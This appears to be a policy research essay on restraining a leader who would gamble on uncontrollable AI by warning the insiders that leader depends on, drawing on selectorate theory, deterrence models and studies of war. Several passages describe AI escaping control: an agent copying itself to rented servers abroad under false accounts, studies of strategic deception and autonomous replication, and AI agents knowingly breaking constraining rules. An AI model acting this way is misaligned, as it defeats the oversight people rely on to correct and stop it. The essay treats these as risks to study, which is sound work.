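# Restraining a leader who would gamble on uncontrollable AI by warning the officers, officials and scientists around them

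## The proposal and the five premises it rests on

Deterrence means stopping adversaries from acting by convincing them that the act will do them more harm than good. It works only on the kind of adversary described in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a study of defence planning, as one who can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course to avoid punishment. That passage is about AI systems that have escaped human control and may do none of these things. A human leader can also be hard to deter. A leader may know that an advanced AI system could escape control and build it anyway, because it might make the country dominant. Such a leader would learn little from a warning, and a threat of punishment would only add another risk to a gamble they have already accepted.

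One proposed answer is to warn the officers, officials and scientists whose work or support the leader depends on. These insiders may be less willing to gamble, and they may be able to stop the project.

### Loss of control, superintelligence and risk acceptance

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose engineers shut down an AI agent that has already copied itself to rented servers abroad, where it keeps working under false accounts. The engineers still have the original machine but have lost control of the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions for this: the system is capable of undermining human control, it has a propensity to do so, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. *The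 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts cases in which people passively cede control, with no AI system working against them.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, found that existing definitions of loss of control differ even on whether people could ever regain it. They sort the scenarios into three degrees. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction. A warning has to be clear about which degree it means, because a general may well regard bounded loss of control as the kind of risk armies take all the time.

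A leader who wants to discount the danger can point to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, in which Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That label describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control, and the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. Later events are more worrying. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite investigations from August 2026 into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. They still expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

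Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would surpass the best physicists, programmers, generals and negotiators in their own fields, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster can only play chess. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that a state might want superintelligence because it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They think the most plausible path to it is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research on their own with very little human oversight. They say recursion is also a plausible path to losing control of AI.

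A risk-acceptant leader prefers a gamble to a safe outcome of equal expected value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader values losing control at 0, today's balance of power at 60 and dominance at 100. A project with a 40 per cent chance of losing control and a 60 per cent chance of dominance then has an expected value of 60, the same as doing nothing. A risk-neutral leader would have no preference between the two, but a risk-acceptant leader would go ahead, and might do so even if the chance of losing control were 50 per cent.

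Leaders who are not drawn to gambling can behave in the same way if the safe outcome looks bad to them. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than lost control and cares above all about its own survival, it will build. To generalise, let *p* be the chance of losing control by going ahead and *q* the chance that the rival gets there first if the leader holds back, and count both outcomes as worth zero. A risk-neutral leader goes ahead whenever (1 − *p*) × the value of dominance is greater than (1 − *q*) × the value of the present balance. If the present balance is worth 60 per cent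 as much as dominance, a leader with no rival accepts a chance of losing control of up to 40 per cent. A 20 per cent chance that a rival wins raises that limit to 52 per cent.

Reassurance about the rival's intentions lowers *q* and may be enough to restrain a frightened leader, but it does much less to restrain one who simply likes the odds.

### Threats between states, and shared fear

The best-known plan for deterring a bid for AI dominance is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025. Under MAIM, states warn that they will sabotage any rival project that threatens to give one country overwhelming power. They could do this covertly, by interfering with the training of AI models, or go as far as physically attacking data centres. If every government expects this response, none should attempt such a project.

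The threat works only if governments see a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that they would, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and a country that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja take up another objection, from Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND, that a state loses its programme whether it stops under threat or carries on and is sabotaged. A leader who wants to gamble therefore has little to lose by trying.

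Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a rival who pursues superintelligence whatever the consequences. Threats tied to the riskiest methods, above all recursion, could push the rival towards safer ones, and protecting the project against attack would use up resources. They also doubt that any state would persist under such threats. That is a fair answer if the rival weighs the consequences. Against a determined gambler, threats offer delay and added expense but leave the decision with the same person. Writing on MAIM tends to treat the leader and the state as one. For example, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the argument, discusses how Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond to an approaching American monopoly.

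Other writers hope that fear of the technology itself will restrain states. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and races only if it expects the other to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also of RAND, reach a related result in a two-player model, where mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan (2025) summarises the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

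Tan's own model implies the opposite. It assumes that the race is already under way and that a catastrophe would harm both sides equally, whoever caused it. The catastrophe therefore lowers the value of waiting as much as the value of deploying, so only the prize affects the choice, and a worse catastrophe would not slow the players. If these assumptions hold, telling a leader how terrible it would be to lose control will not restrain them unless they also come to believe that the rival might hold back.

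### Five premises

All of these models have one player per country. The insider strategy starts from the fact that a leader needs other people to carry out a decision. Its aim is to bring credible information about loss of control to those whose advice, delay or refusal could stop a project that the leader wants. It rests on five premises:

1. Dependence: the leader cannot run the AI project, or cannot stay in power, without these people.
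2. Greater caution: they are less willing than the leader to accept a chance of losing control.
3. Persuasion: outsiders can convince them that the danger is real, even when the warning comes from a rival country.
4. Capacity to act: once convinced, they can do something that changes the outcome, for example by objecting together, withholding their work or refusing an order.
5. No way around them: the leader cannot replace them with more willing people or bypass them, whether through a second laboratory or through AI systems that do their jobs.

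The strategy needs all five premises. A leader who does not depend on the insiders can ignore them. There is also a real possibility that the insiders are as keen on the gamble as the leader, in which case the warning reaches people who have already accepted the risk. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. Insiders who are cautious but distrust the messenger will take the warning for a trick to slow their country down. Those who believe it but have no means of acting cannot restrain the leader. And if the leader can replace them, the strategy may do harm, because the cautious people leave and the reckless ones run the project. This last premise can hold in part, since a leader who needs a year to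 find a new team is still delayed by a year.

Even if each of the five premises is likely, all five together may be unlikely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the chance of all five would be about one in three. At 70 per cent it would be about one in six. These figures are only illustrative, and in practice some of the premises tend to hold or fail together. For example, people whom the leader cannot do without are usually hard to replace. Other premises make each other less likely. Selectorate theory, a political-science account of how leaders keep power, would suggest that a leader who depends on a handful of people has good reason to pick them for loyalty, and loyal people are harder for a foreigner to persuade. The premises must also hold for the same people, or for people who listen to one another, because cautious scientists don't help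 the strategy if the powerful generals never hear from them.

The leader could govern any country. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they quote Donald Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. Chinese outsiders may find American insiders as useful as American outsiders find Chinese insiders.

### Neighbouring strategies

Unlike regime change, which aims to remove the leader, the insider strategy leaves the leader in office and tries to change one decision. In practice the two can be hard to distinguish, because the insiders' strongest hold over a leader may be the possibility of removal. A leader who learns that foreigners have been warning the generals will probably suspect a plot, whatever the warning was about.

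The insider strategy gives information to insiders, whereas recruiting spies gets secrets out of them. Spies have to hide what they are doing, as did the people who leaked the Manhattan Project's work to the Soviet Union. The insider strategy benefits from openness, because a scientist can show a foreign safety study to a colleague or a minister and they can judge it together. Counter-intelligence services may ignore this difference.

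The obvious first step is to persuade the leader directly, at least if the leader gambles out of fear. Mazarr proposes formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions for keeping AI under control, since no state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence. As a precedent, they cite the United States telling the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such measures are compatible with warning insiders and may make the warnings more believable.

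Efforts to divide a rival from its allies target other governments. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a state's allies would have grounds for grave concern if that state began a recursion, because loss of control would threaten them too. Allies can protest or withhold supplies, but they do not attend the leader's meetings or run the leader's laboratories.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone the leader could not easily do without. The head of a national laboratory is one, as are the general who would connect an AI system to weapons and the official who allocates chips and electricity. Ordinary citizens are not insiders, and neither is an engineer whom the project could quickly replace. Where private companies build the most advanced AI, their senior researchers and managers are also insiders.

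Scientists are the easiest to reach and the best able to judge a warning. They test for two of the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability and propensity. They also read foreign papers and meet foreign colleagues, as Soviet and Western scientists did at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War. Some have been very firm about which risks are unacceptable. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped to lead the Manhattan Project, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run the chance that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere and end mankind. But scientists seldom make the final decision on policy, and their leverage depends on how hard it is to get the work done without them.

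Officials and officers have more say over the third condition, which covers where people deploy a system and what they allow it to do. Officials control budgets, permits and many of the documents the leader sees. They meet foreign counterparts, though usually under instruction, and a leader can easily dismiss most of them. Officers command people and weapons, so a leader has to take their refusal seriously and will watch them closely. An officer who spoke privately with a rival's envoy could be dismissed or punished more severely.

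The people outsiders can most easily convince are often not the ones the leader most fears losing. A scientist who understands the warning will usually have to pass it to an official who can raise it with the leader, or to an officer whose refusal would matter.

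## Whose support a leader needs, and what it costs to keep

The first premise, dependence, holds to some degree for every leader. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus. The degree varies, though, and the paper gives the example of states that rely largely on oil revenue and so need their citizens less.

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith developed selectorate theory around the turn of the century to work out whom a leader depends on and how much the leader must give them to keep their support. Their main conclusion is that a leader can keep supporters loyal by giving them very little when the ruling group is small and the pool of possible replacements is large. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain a dictator through the people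 nearby.

### The selectorate and the winning coalition

The selectorate (S) is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader and some chance of joining the ruling group. The winning coalition (W) is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. S and W also stand for the number of people in each group. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine how much of it a leader needs. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the winning coalition a few powerful members. A monarch may depend on a handful of relatives in a small royal family. A dictator who holds rigged elections has a small coalition and a huge selectorate, because almost anyone has a slight chance of joining the ruling group.

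Leaders reward their supporters with both public and private goods. Public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country. Private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and jobs for friends, go only to the people the leader chooses. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, imagine a leader with $1,000 who could spend all of it on a public good worth $20 to each person. If the leader's coalition has ten members, the leader could instead give each of them $100, which they would prefer. If it has 100 members, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good.

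Precautions against loss of control are a public good in this sense, since they protect everyone and cost money that the leader could give to supporters. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect leaders with small coalitions to neglect these precautions, even if nobody in the government likes taking risks.

The theory is about who keeps a leader in office, so it fits officers and senior officials better than it fits scientists. A leader may need scientists' work without having to fear that they will back a rival.

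### Why supporters stay loyal

In the 2002 model, a challenger appears in every round. To take power, the challenger must attract at least one member of the leader's coalition, plus enough other people to form a coalition of the same size. The challenger can offer these people the whole budget for the first round. The leader's supporters stay even though the leader offers them much less.

The leader's supporters stay because they cannot rely on the challenger to keep them after the first round. Each politician in the model likes some people more than others and wants a coalition of people they like. Supporters already know that the leader likes them, but they do not know whom the challenger likes, and once in office the challenger can replace the people who helped. A defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is W/S. If that chance is small, a defector gets one large payment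 and then, very probably, nothing.

A simplified example gives a sense of the amounts. It is an illustration and not a published result, although its formula is a special case of the condition that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive. It leaves out public goods and assumes that personal liking has almost no value in itself. The leader has a budget of 100 in each period and needs ten supporters. Supporters value a payment in the next period at 90 per cent of the same payment today, which economists call a discount factor of 0.9. Let *g* be what the leader pays each supporter per period. A supporter stays if

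*g* / (1 − 0.9) ≥ 100/10 + (0.9/0.1) × (W/S) × *g*

The left side, 10*g*, is the value of receiving *g* in every period. On the right, 100/10 is the supporter's share if the challenger splits the whole budget among ten people. The last term is the value of receiving *g* in every later period, multiplied by the chance of still being in the coalition.

With a selectorate of 1,000, a defector has a 1 per cent chance of keeping a place, and the leader has to pay each supporter about 1.01. The coalition costs about 10 out of 100, which leaves 90 for whatever the leader wants, including an AI project. With a selectorate of 20, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and the leader has to pay each supporter about 1.82, which leaves 82. The tendency of supporters to stay loyal when W/S is small is called the loyalty norm.

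Similar reasoning suggests that a leader must offer more to keep scarce experts than to keep generals, whom hundreds of ambitious colonels could replace. A researcher whom any government would want to employ has less to fear from a change of leader.

Patient supporters cost less to keep. If the supporters in the example valued the next period's payment at only half of today's, the leader with a selectorate of 1,000 would have to pay each of them about 5. An officer who expects AI to overturn the political order within a few years, and so gives little weight to later rewards, would also cost more to keep.

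The example also assumes that supporters are sure of their places under the current leader. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) finds that if they are as unsure of their places under the leader as under the challenger, the leader must match the challenger's offer. In the example, the payment would rise from 1.01 to 10, the leader's entire budget.

New leaders are often close to this position. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Political Life Cycles*, recall that two of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro appointed in 1959 had gone by the end of the year, and that he replaced four more in 1960. In their model, a leader gradually learns which supporters to trust and replaces the others. Those who survive the first reshuffles can be fairly confident of staying, so the leader can pay them less. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, give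 a formula for a supporter's chance of surviving each period. If S is 1,000, W is 10 and the leader has an even chance in each period of spotting a supporter they dislike, a supporter's chance of surviving the period is about 50 per cent at the start of the leader's rule, 62 per cent after five periods and 96 per cent after ten.

Timing therefore matters for the insider strategy. A new leader's supporters are anxious, and the leader must give them a lot to keep their support. After ten years, most of the anxious supporters are gone.

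### What a dangerous AI project adds to the price

Suppose that the leader in the example, with a selectorate of 1,000, now starts an AI project with a 15 per cent chance of destroying everything, and that a challenger would cancel it. The danger comes once, at the start. A supporter who stays has an 85 per cent chance of living to collect any pay, so the condition for loyalty becomes

0.85 × 10*g* ≥ 10 + 0.09*g*

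The payment needed rises only to about 1.19, which raises the coalition's cost to the leader from 10.1 to 11.9 per period. That is remarkably little compensation for a 15 per cent chance of general destruction, and it follows from treating death as a loss of income.

Most people have more to lose than that. Let *H* be the value a supporter places on their life, family and country, in the same units as pay. Staying loyal now carries an extra expected loss of 0.15*H*, for which the leader must compensate them. At the original rate, all of a supporter's future pay is worth about 10 today. If *H* is ten times that, or 100, the payment needed rises to about 3. If *H* is 500, it rises to about 10 each, which uses up the budget. Above that, the leader can't afford to keep them.

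A leader in this position can still stay in power by cancelling the project, which brings the price of loyalty back to 1.01. Supporters can push the leader to do this without overthrowing anyone, as long as the leader believes they would rather leave than share the risk.

However, the calculation is sensitive to the size of the prize. If success permanently enlarged the budget, future challengers could offer supporters more, so the leader would have to pay them more too. If the increase were about a fifth, supporters who care only about income would need no extra payment today. With *H* at 500, the budget would have to grow about elevenfold, which is a lot for an ordinary project but perhaps not for one that promises world dominance.

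Supporters can expect this only if the leader will still need them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a leader could replace human personnel with sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal only to that leader. An insider who expected to be replaced would have reason to fear the project's success as well as its failure.

### A harm that no supporter can escape

Loss of control over AI, at least in its strict form, is a public bad, meaning it harms everyone, inside or outside the leader's coalition. A leader who can protect ten generals from poverty and prosecution, and their children from military service, still cannot protect them from human extinction.

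This weakens the loyalty norm. Defectors usually risk losing their private goods, because a new leader may drop them. But if the new leader cancels a dangerous AI project, the defectors are safer even if they are dropped. In the example, W/S multiplies only the defector's later pay, not *H*. A large pool of replacements therefore lets a leader pay greedy supporters less, but it doesn't reduce the amount needed to offset their fear. However, supporters who stay quiet gain just as much if somebody else takes the risk of defecting, which makes it harder for plotters to act together.

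Insiders may be better protected against a slower or less complete loss of control. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models how humans and AI systems share the gains from cooperation as the systems become more capable. In the model, a small elite that controls what the AI depends on, such as computing power and its supply chain, stays better off than it was before AI until the systems are nearly independent. This holds even if the AI does not share the elite's goals. The rest of the population has less bargaining power and can start to lose much earlier. An official who allocates chips belongs to the elite in this model, and may be among the last to feel any loss.

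The public bad helps the strategy only if supporters believe a challenger would stop the project. If they expect the challenger to continue it, they see the same 15 per cent risk under either leader. The risk then cancels out of the comparison, as in Tan's model of rival states, and the payment needed falls back to 1.01, however large *H* is. Even partial doubt lowers the payment substantially. If supporters with *H* at 500 see only a one-in-five chance that the challenger would cancel the project, the leader can keep them for about 2.8 each instead of 10.

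Insiders have good reason to doubt a challenger's promise to cancel an AI project. Selectorate theory assumes that promises made while seeking power are not binding afterwards, and the new leader would inherit the laboratory, the same potential rewards and the same foreign rival. Insiders could more easily believe a challenger who had made personal sacrifices to oppose the project, or one whose own supporters ran the laboratory and wanted it closed.

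Insiders have less reason to turn against their leader if they think another country will build the same system once theirs stops, because cancelling their own project would then remove only part of the danger. A foreign government that warns them about loss of control while racing ahead with its own project therefore gives them a reason to stay loyal.

### Leaders who are about to die

No one has tested how supporters react to a dangerous AI project, but *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2018) provides evidence on how they react when a leader is seriously ill and the rewards may soon stop. A dying leader cannot promise future rewards, and the successor will probably reshuffle the coalition, so supporters have less reason to stay. If the leader has a chance *h* of surviving to the next period, a supporter who stays loyal has a chance *h* + (1 − *h*) × W/S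 of keeping their place. As *h* falls towards zero, staying becomes no safer than defecting, and the leader loses their advantage over a challenger.

If *h* is 0.85 and W/S is 0.01, an insider has an 85.15 per cent chance of keeping their place. An insider who cares only about income would therefore see almost no difference between a 15 per cent chance that AI destroys everything and a 15 per cent chance that the leader dies.

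Bueno de Mesquita and Smith collected causes of death from obituaries and compared them with records of how leaders lost office. Their main analysis covers 1,473 leaders. In the year a leader dies of a chronic illness such as cancer, which people close to the leader would probably have noticed, the risk of being deposed is nearly four times that of a healthy leader. In the year a leader dies of another natural cause, the risk is about two and a half times that of a healthy leader. A leader who will die of a chronic illness in the following year has about a 70 per cent higher risk of removal by regular means. The estimate for coups and revolutions is similar but falls just short of statistical significance.

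Economic growth rose as chronically ill leaders approached death, as one would expect if they were spending more to keep their supporters. This suggests that sick leaders don't lose office simply because they govern badly.

This is reasonable evidence that supporters think ahead and desert leaders who cannot offer them a future. The theory also predicts that the effect will be strongest in small coalitions, where private rewards matter most. That prediction matters here, but the estimates differ little between small and large coalitions. The measures are crude, with five possible sizes for the winning coalition and three for the selectorate, and other political scientists have criticised them. A leader in their last year of life is also a much clearer case than a leader whose AI project has a disputed chance of disaster.

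The study's findings on secrecy are the most encouraging for the insider strategy. A sick leader does best to hide the illness, because supporters who do not know about it stay loyal for the same rewards as before. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986 as chronically ill leaders whose supporters did not defend them against mass movements. A leader with a dangerous AI project has the same reason to hide alarming test results from supporters. If they believed an outside warning, it would work like a leaked diagnosis. But while supporters can usually expect a dying leader's successor to be healthier, they can be less sure that a new leader would stop the AI project.

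### War and small coalitions

Starting a war is perhaps the closest historical parallel to starting a dangerous AI project, since in both cases a leader takes a risk on behalf of the whole country and may gain personally if it succeeds. Selectorate theory predicts that leaders with small coalitions will be less careful about starting wars, because supporters who live on private goods lose little from a defeat as long as the payments continue. Saddam Hussein was badly defeated after invading Kuwait in 1990, but he remained in power because his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings that followed. The theory also predicts that leaders with small coalitions will put less effort into winning, since money spent on the army cannot go to supporters.

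Valenzuela Correa and Smith add that this freedom takes time to acquire. In military disputes involving 178 countries between 1840 and 2014, they found that new democratic and non-democratic leaders start disputes at similar rates. Over time, democratic leaders become less likely to start them and non-democratic leaders more likely, and the difference is sharp for violent disputes. However, the study puts all non-democracies in one group. Jessica Weeks has found that dictators whose insiders can punish them start conflicts about as rarely as democracies do, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that small coalitions leave leaders freer to start them.

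If the pattern carries over to AI, it weakens the case for the insider strategy. The leaders most free to gamble would be those who have ruled for a long time with a small coalition, and they also pay the least for loyalty. The parallel fails for a strict loss of control, because no leader could survive one the way Saddam survived defeat in Kuwait, but it holds better for a bounded loss of control, which a leader might well outlast.

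Valenzuela Correa and Smith's model also predicts that a leader who is likely to lose office anyway may start a dispute in the hope that a lucky result will save them. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Valenzuela Correa and Smith did not test this prediction directly. If it is right, a campaign that frightens the coalition without persuading it to act could make a risky AI project more attractive to the leader.

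The theory's best-known application to war is less well supported. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 1999) used the theory to explain why democracies so rarely fight one another. Leaders with large coalitions are more likely to lose office after a defeat, so they start only wars they expect to win, and they commit extra resources once a war begins. Two democracies in a dispute each face an opponent that will fight hard, so they avoid war.

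The objection comes from the view that war is a failure of bargaining. War harms both sides, so two governments with the same expectations about who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. If a democracy would fight harder, its rival should concede more. The extra effort changes the terms of the settlement but does not explain why some pairs of countries settle and others fight. On this view, they fight when something prevents a deal. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides on regime type and war, lists the usual obstacles: a prize the two sides cannot divide, uncertainty about the opponent, and shifts in power that make promises unreliable.

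A race for superintelligence could involve all of these, however large either country's winning coalition is. So a large coalition does not guarantee that a government will avoid the gamble.

Coalition size might still affect how attractive the gamble looks to each member. James Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) compares an autocrat with the citizens of a democracy. Each citizen would gain less from conquest than the autocrat, because more people share the spoils, but would also lose less from defeat, since higher taxes are not as bad as losing office. Which effect is stronger depends on how much people dislike risk and how costly the war is. If the gamble risks strict loss of control, a larger coalition would still divide the gains among more people, but each member would stand to lose everything.

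## Whether insiders are more cautious than the leader

The insider strategy works only if some of the people around the leader would turn down a gamble the leader wants to take. That depends partly on why the leader wants to take it. The leader may like taking risks, face a bad alternative such as losing power, or think the danger is small.

A warning about loss of control directly changes only people's estimate of the danger. It doesn't reduce a leader's appetite for risk or protect a leader who faces ruin without the gamble. But if insiders are less willing to take risks than the leader, or would be better off than the leader if nothing changed, the same warning may change their minds but not the leader's.

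### When the same warning divides them

Suppose that a successful AI project is worth 1 to someone, the status quo is worth *s* and catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the project has an expected value of (1 − *p*) − *pC*. A risk-neutral person prefers it to the status quo if

*p* < (1 − *s*)/(1 + *C*)

Let *C* be 1, so that catastrophe is as bad as success is good. A leader who is close to losing power might value the status quo at 0.2, and would gamble if the chance of catastrophe were below 40 per cent. An insider with a secure career might value it at 0.7, and would gamble only if the chance were below 15 per cent. If both estimate the same risk, they disagree about the project only when that risk is between 15 and 40 per cent.

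A warning that raises both their estimates from 5 to 10 per cent therefore changes neither person's position. A rise from 10 to 25 per cent turns the insider against the project but leaves the leader in favour. If the estimates rise to 50 per cent, the leader also wants to stop, so the insider strategy is unnecessary.

Two people in the same circumstances can accept different levels of risk if one of them likes risk more. On a scale from 0 for catastrophe to 1 for success, the insider in the example values the status quo at 0.85. A leader who is just as secure but likes risk might value each point on this scale at its square. The status quo would then be worth only 0.72 to the leader, who would accept up to a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe.

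If the leader merely underestimates the danger, the insiders need only show the leader the test results, and don't have to threaten anyone. For example, the leader might, like the insider, accept a risk of up to 15 per cent, but believe after flattering briefings that the risk is 5 per cent, while the scientists who ran the tests put it at 25 per cent.

If a campaign to warn insiders makes the leader suspect a plot whether or not the project continues, the status quo becomes less valuable to the leader. In the example, at *s* = 0, the leader would then accept a risk of up to 50 per cent instead of 40. Promising the leader a safe retirement would lower the risk they would accept.

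### Gambling for resurrection

A leader who gambles for resurrection is like a football team that is losing near the end of a match and sends its goalkeeper forward. The team will probably concede another goal, but losing by one more goal is hardly worse. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analysed this gamble in foreign interventions, where a leader usually knows much more than the public about how the intervention is going.

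*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that a leader may gamble in this way even if everyone has the same information and the leader has no special liking for risk. In the paper's model, leaders care only about staying in office, which takes the support of more than half the selectorate. Each member is more likely to support the leader if a crisis ends well for the country. When a majority is in doubt, a small change in the outcome has a large effect on whether the leader stays in office.

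Suppose the outcome is scored from 0 to 1, and the score equals each member's chance of supporting the leader. With a selectorate of 200, their formula gives a leader who accepts a certain outcome of 0.4 about an 8 per cent chance of staying in office. A gamble with equal chances of 0.3 and 0.5 has the same average outcome but raises that chance to about 25 per cent, so the leader would gamble. If the same leader could count on 0.6, the chance of staying in office would be 92 per cent. A similar gamble between 0.5 and 0.7 would lower it to 75 per cent, so the leader would play safe.

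James Fearon has argued that risk-acceptant leaders are rare. Goemans and Fey reply that people who would gamble in any circumstances are rare, but that leaders who gamble only when they are in trouble seem fairly common. Personal traits also matter. According to *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, a War on the Rocks review of a book on leaders' backgrounds, the traits linked to war often matter more in autocracies than in democracies, although risk-prone leaders do not always find an occasion to fight.

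Goemans and Fey's main historical case is Germany's decision to begin unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. In December 1916, Woodrow Wilson asked the warring countries for their peace terms. David Lloyd George, the new British prime minister, demanded restitution, reparations and guarantees against Prussian militarism, terms that British leaders knew Germany would reject. By then Germany's leaders were pessimistic about winning. Unwilling to offer the working class political reform, they had hoped to reward it with conquered land and money from the defeated countries. They expected a peace without these gains to lead to revolution. On 9 January 1917 they chose the submarine campaign, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war.

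British leaders could be more patient because they expected to win eventually and could reward the public for its sacrifices by giving more people the vote, which they did in 1918.

The German case is discouraging for the insider strategy because the people around the leadership had the same reason to gamble, and their *s* in the formula was as low as the leader's. Generals, industrialists and conservative officials feared losing their privileges, some perhaps more than they feared military defeat. They would have learned nothing new from a foreign warning about the likely American response.

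Insiders are more likely to be cautious if they could expect to do well under another government. A physicist or a career officer might expect that, but a security chief who has jailed the leader's opponents probably could not. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans found that military dictators and monarchs are more likely than civilian dictators to face prison or death after losing power, so they may fear losing office more.

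Insiders can also gamble to save their careers. *Rulers and Generals* (Kedziora and Stone, 2009) models rulers who judge their generals' competence by the results of battles, and argues that autocrats find it harder than democratic leaders to let generals use their expertise. A general who expects to be blamed for a defeat has reason to try something desperate. The head of an AI laboratory who has promised the leader a breakthrough and is behind schedule could be in a similar position.

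### Dictators whose insiders can punish them

If insiders are generally more cautious than leaders, leaders who answer to insiders should take fewer risks. Jessica Weeks tested this for war in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), which sorts dictatorships into four types by whether insiders can hold the leader to account and whether the regime is civilian or military. In a machine, civilian insiders can punish the leader, and in a junta, military officers can. A boss is a civilian leader whom insiders cannot reliably punish, such as Saddam Hussein, and a strongman is a military one, such as Idi Amin in Uganda.

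Weeks studied which countries started militarised disputes between 1946 and 1999. Such disputes range from threats of force to full-scale war. Each observation is a directed dyad-year, meaning one country's opportunity to start a dispute with one other country in one year. India's opportunity to start a dispute with Pakistan counts separately from Pakistan's with India. The basic model has about 900,000 observations.

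Juntas, bosses and strongmen all started disputes more than twice as often as machines. So among civilian regimes, leaders who answered to insiders were much less aggressive. Among military regimes, accountability seemed to reduce aggression less, since juntas were also far more aggressive than machines. Weeks argues that this is because officers learn to see force as a normal policy option, distrust diplomacy and worry about what will happen if they do not act. If so, giving officers power over the leader does little to prevent conflict.

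Weeks finds these results at odds with selectorate theory. W/S, the winning coalition's share of the selectorate, is small in one-party machines and larger in juntas, which have a much smaller selectorate. The theory therefore implies that machines should start more disputes than juntas, but they started fewer. In Weeks's view, the difference depends on whether insiders can act together against the leader and how they regard war, and coalition size measures neither.

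The civilian results support the idea that insiders can restrain a risk-taking leader. However, Weeks argues that personalist regimes, those of bosses and strongmen, tend to bring violent and ambitious people to power. The difference in caution between the leader and the insiders may therefore be largest in the regimes where insiders have the least power to restrain the leader.

### Whether officers are cautious

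In 1938 some German generals wanted to avoid the war Hitler was planning, but a few such cases cannot show what officers usually want. Richard Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977) compared the advice of American officers and civilians on the use of force. By Weeks's count, the officers were more hawkish than the civilians in 21 per cent of cases, equally hawkish in 65 per cent and less hawkish in 14 per cent.

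In nearly two-thirds of cases, a president would have heard much the same from officers and civilian officials. When the two groups disagreed, the officers were more hawkish three times out of five. This means the officers were more cautious than the civilians in about one case in seven. The figures come from a democracy, and they compare officers with civilians in general, not with the head of government.

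Combat experience may affect how cautious insiders are. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam studied more than 2,500 leaders between 1875 and 2004, and found that those who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start armed conflicts. A warning about war might therefore be most effective with officers who have fought in one. The nearest equivalent in AI may be an engineer who has watched a system get out of a test environment.

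*Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016) disputes Weeks's claim that military rule makes a country more aggressive. A government whose neighbours want its territory builds a large army, which makes the army powerful enough to take over. The same quarrel produces disputes with the neighbours. Kim found that juntas were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals. Rivalries over other matters had no clear effect.

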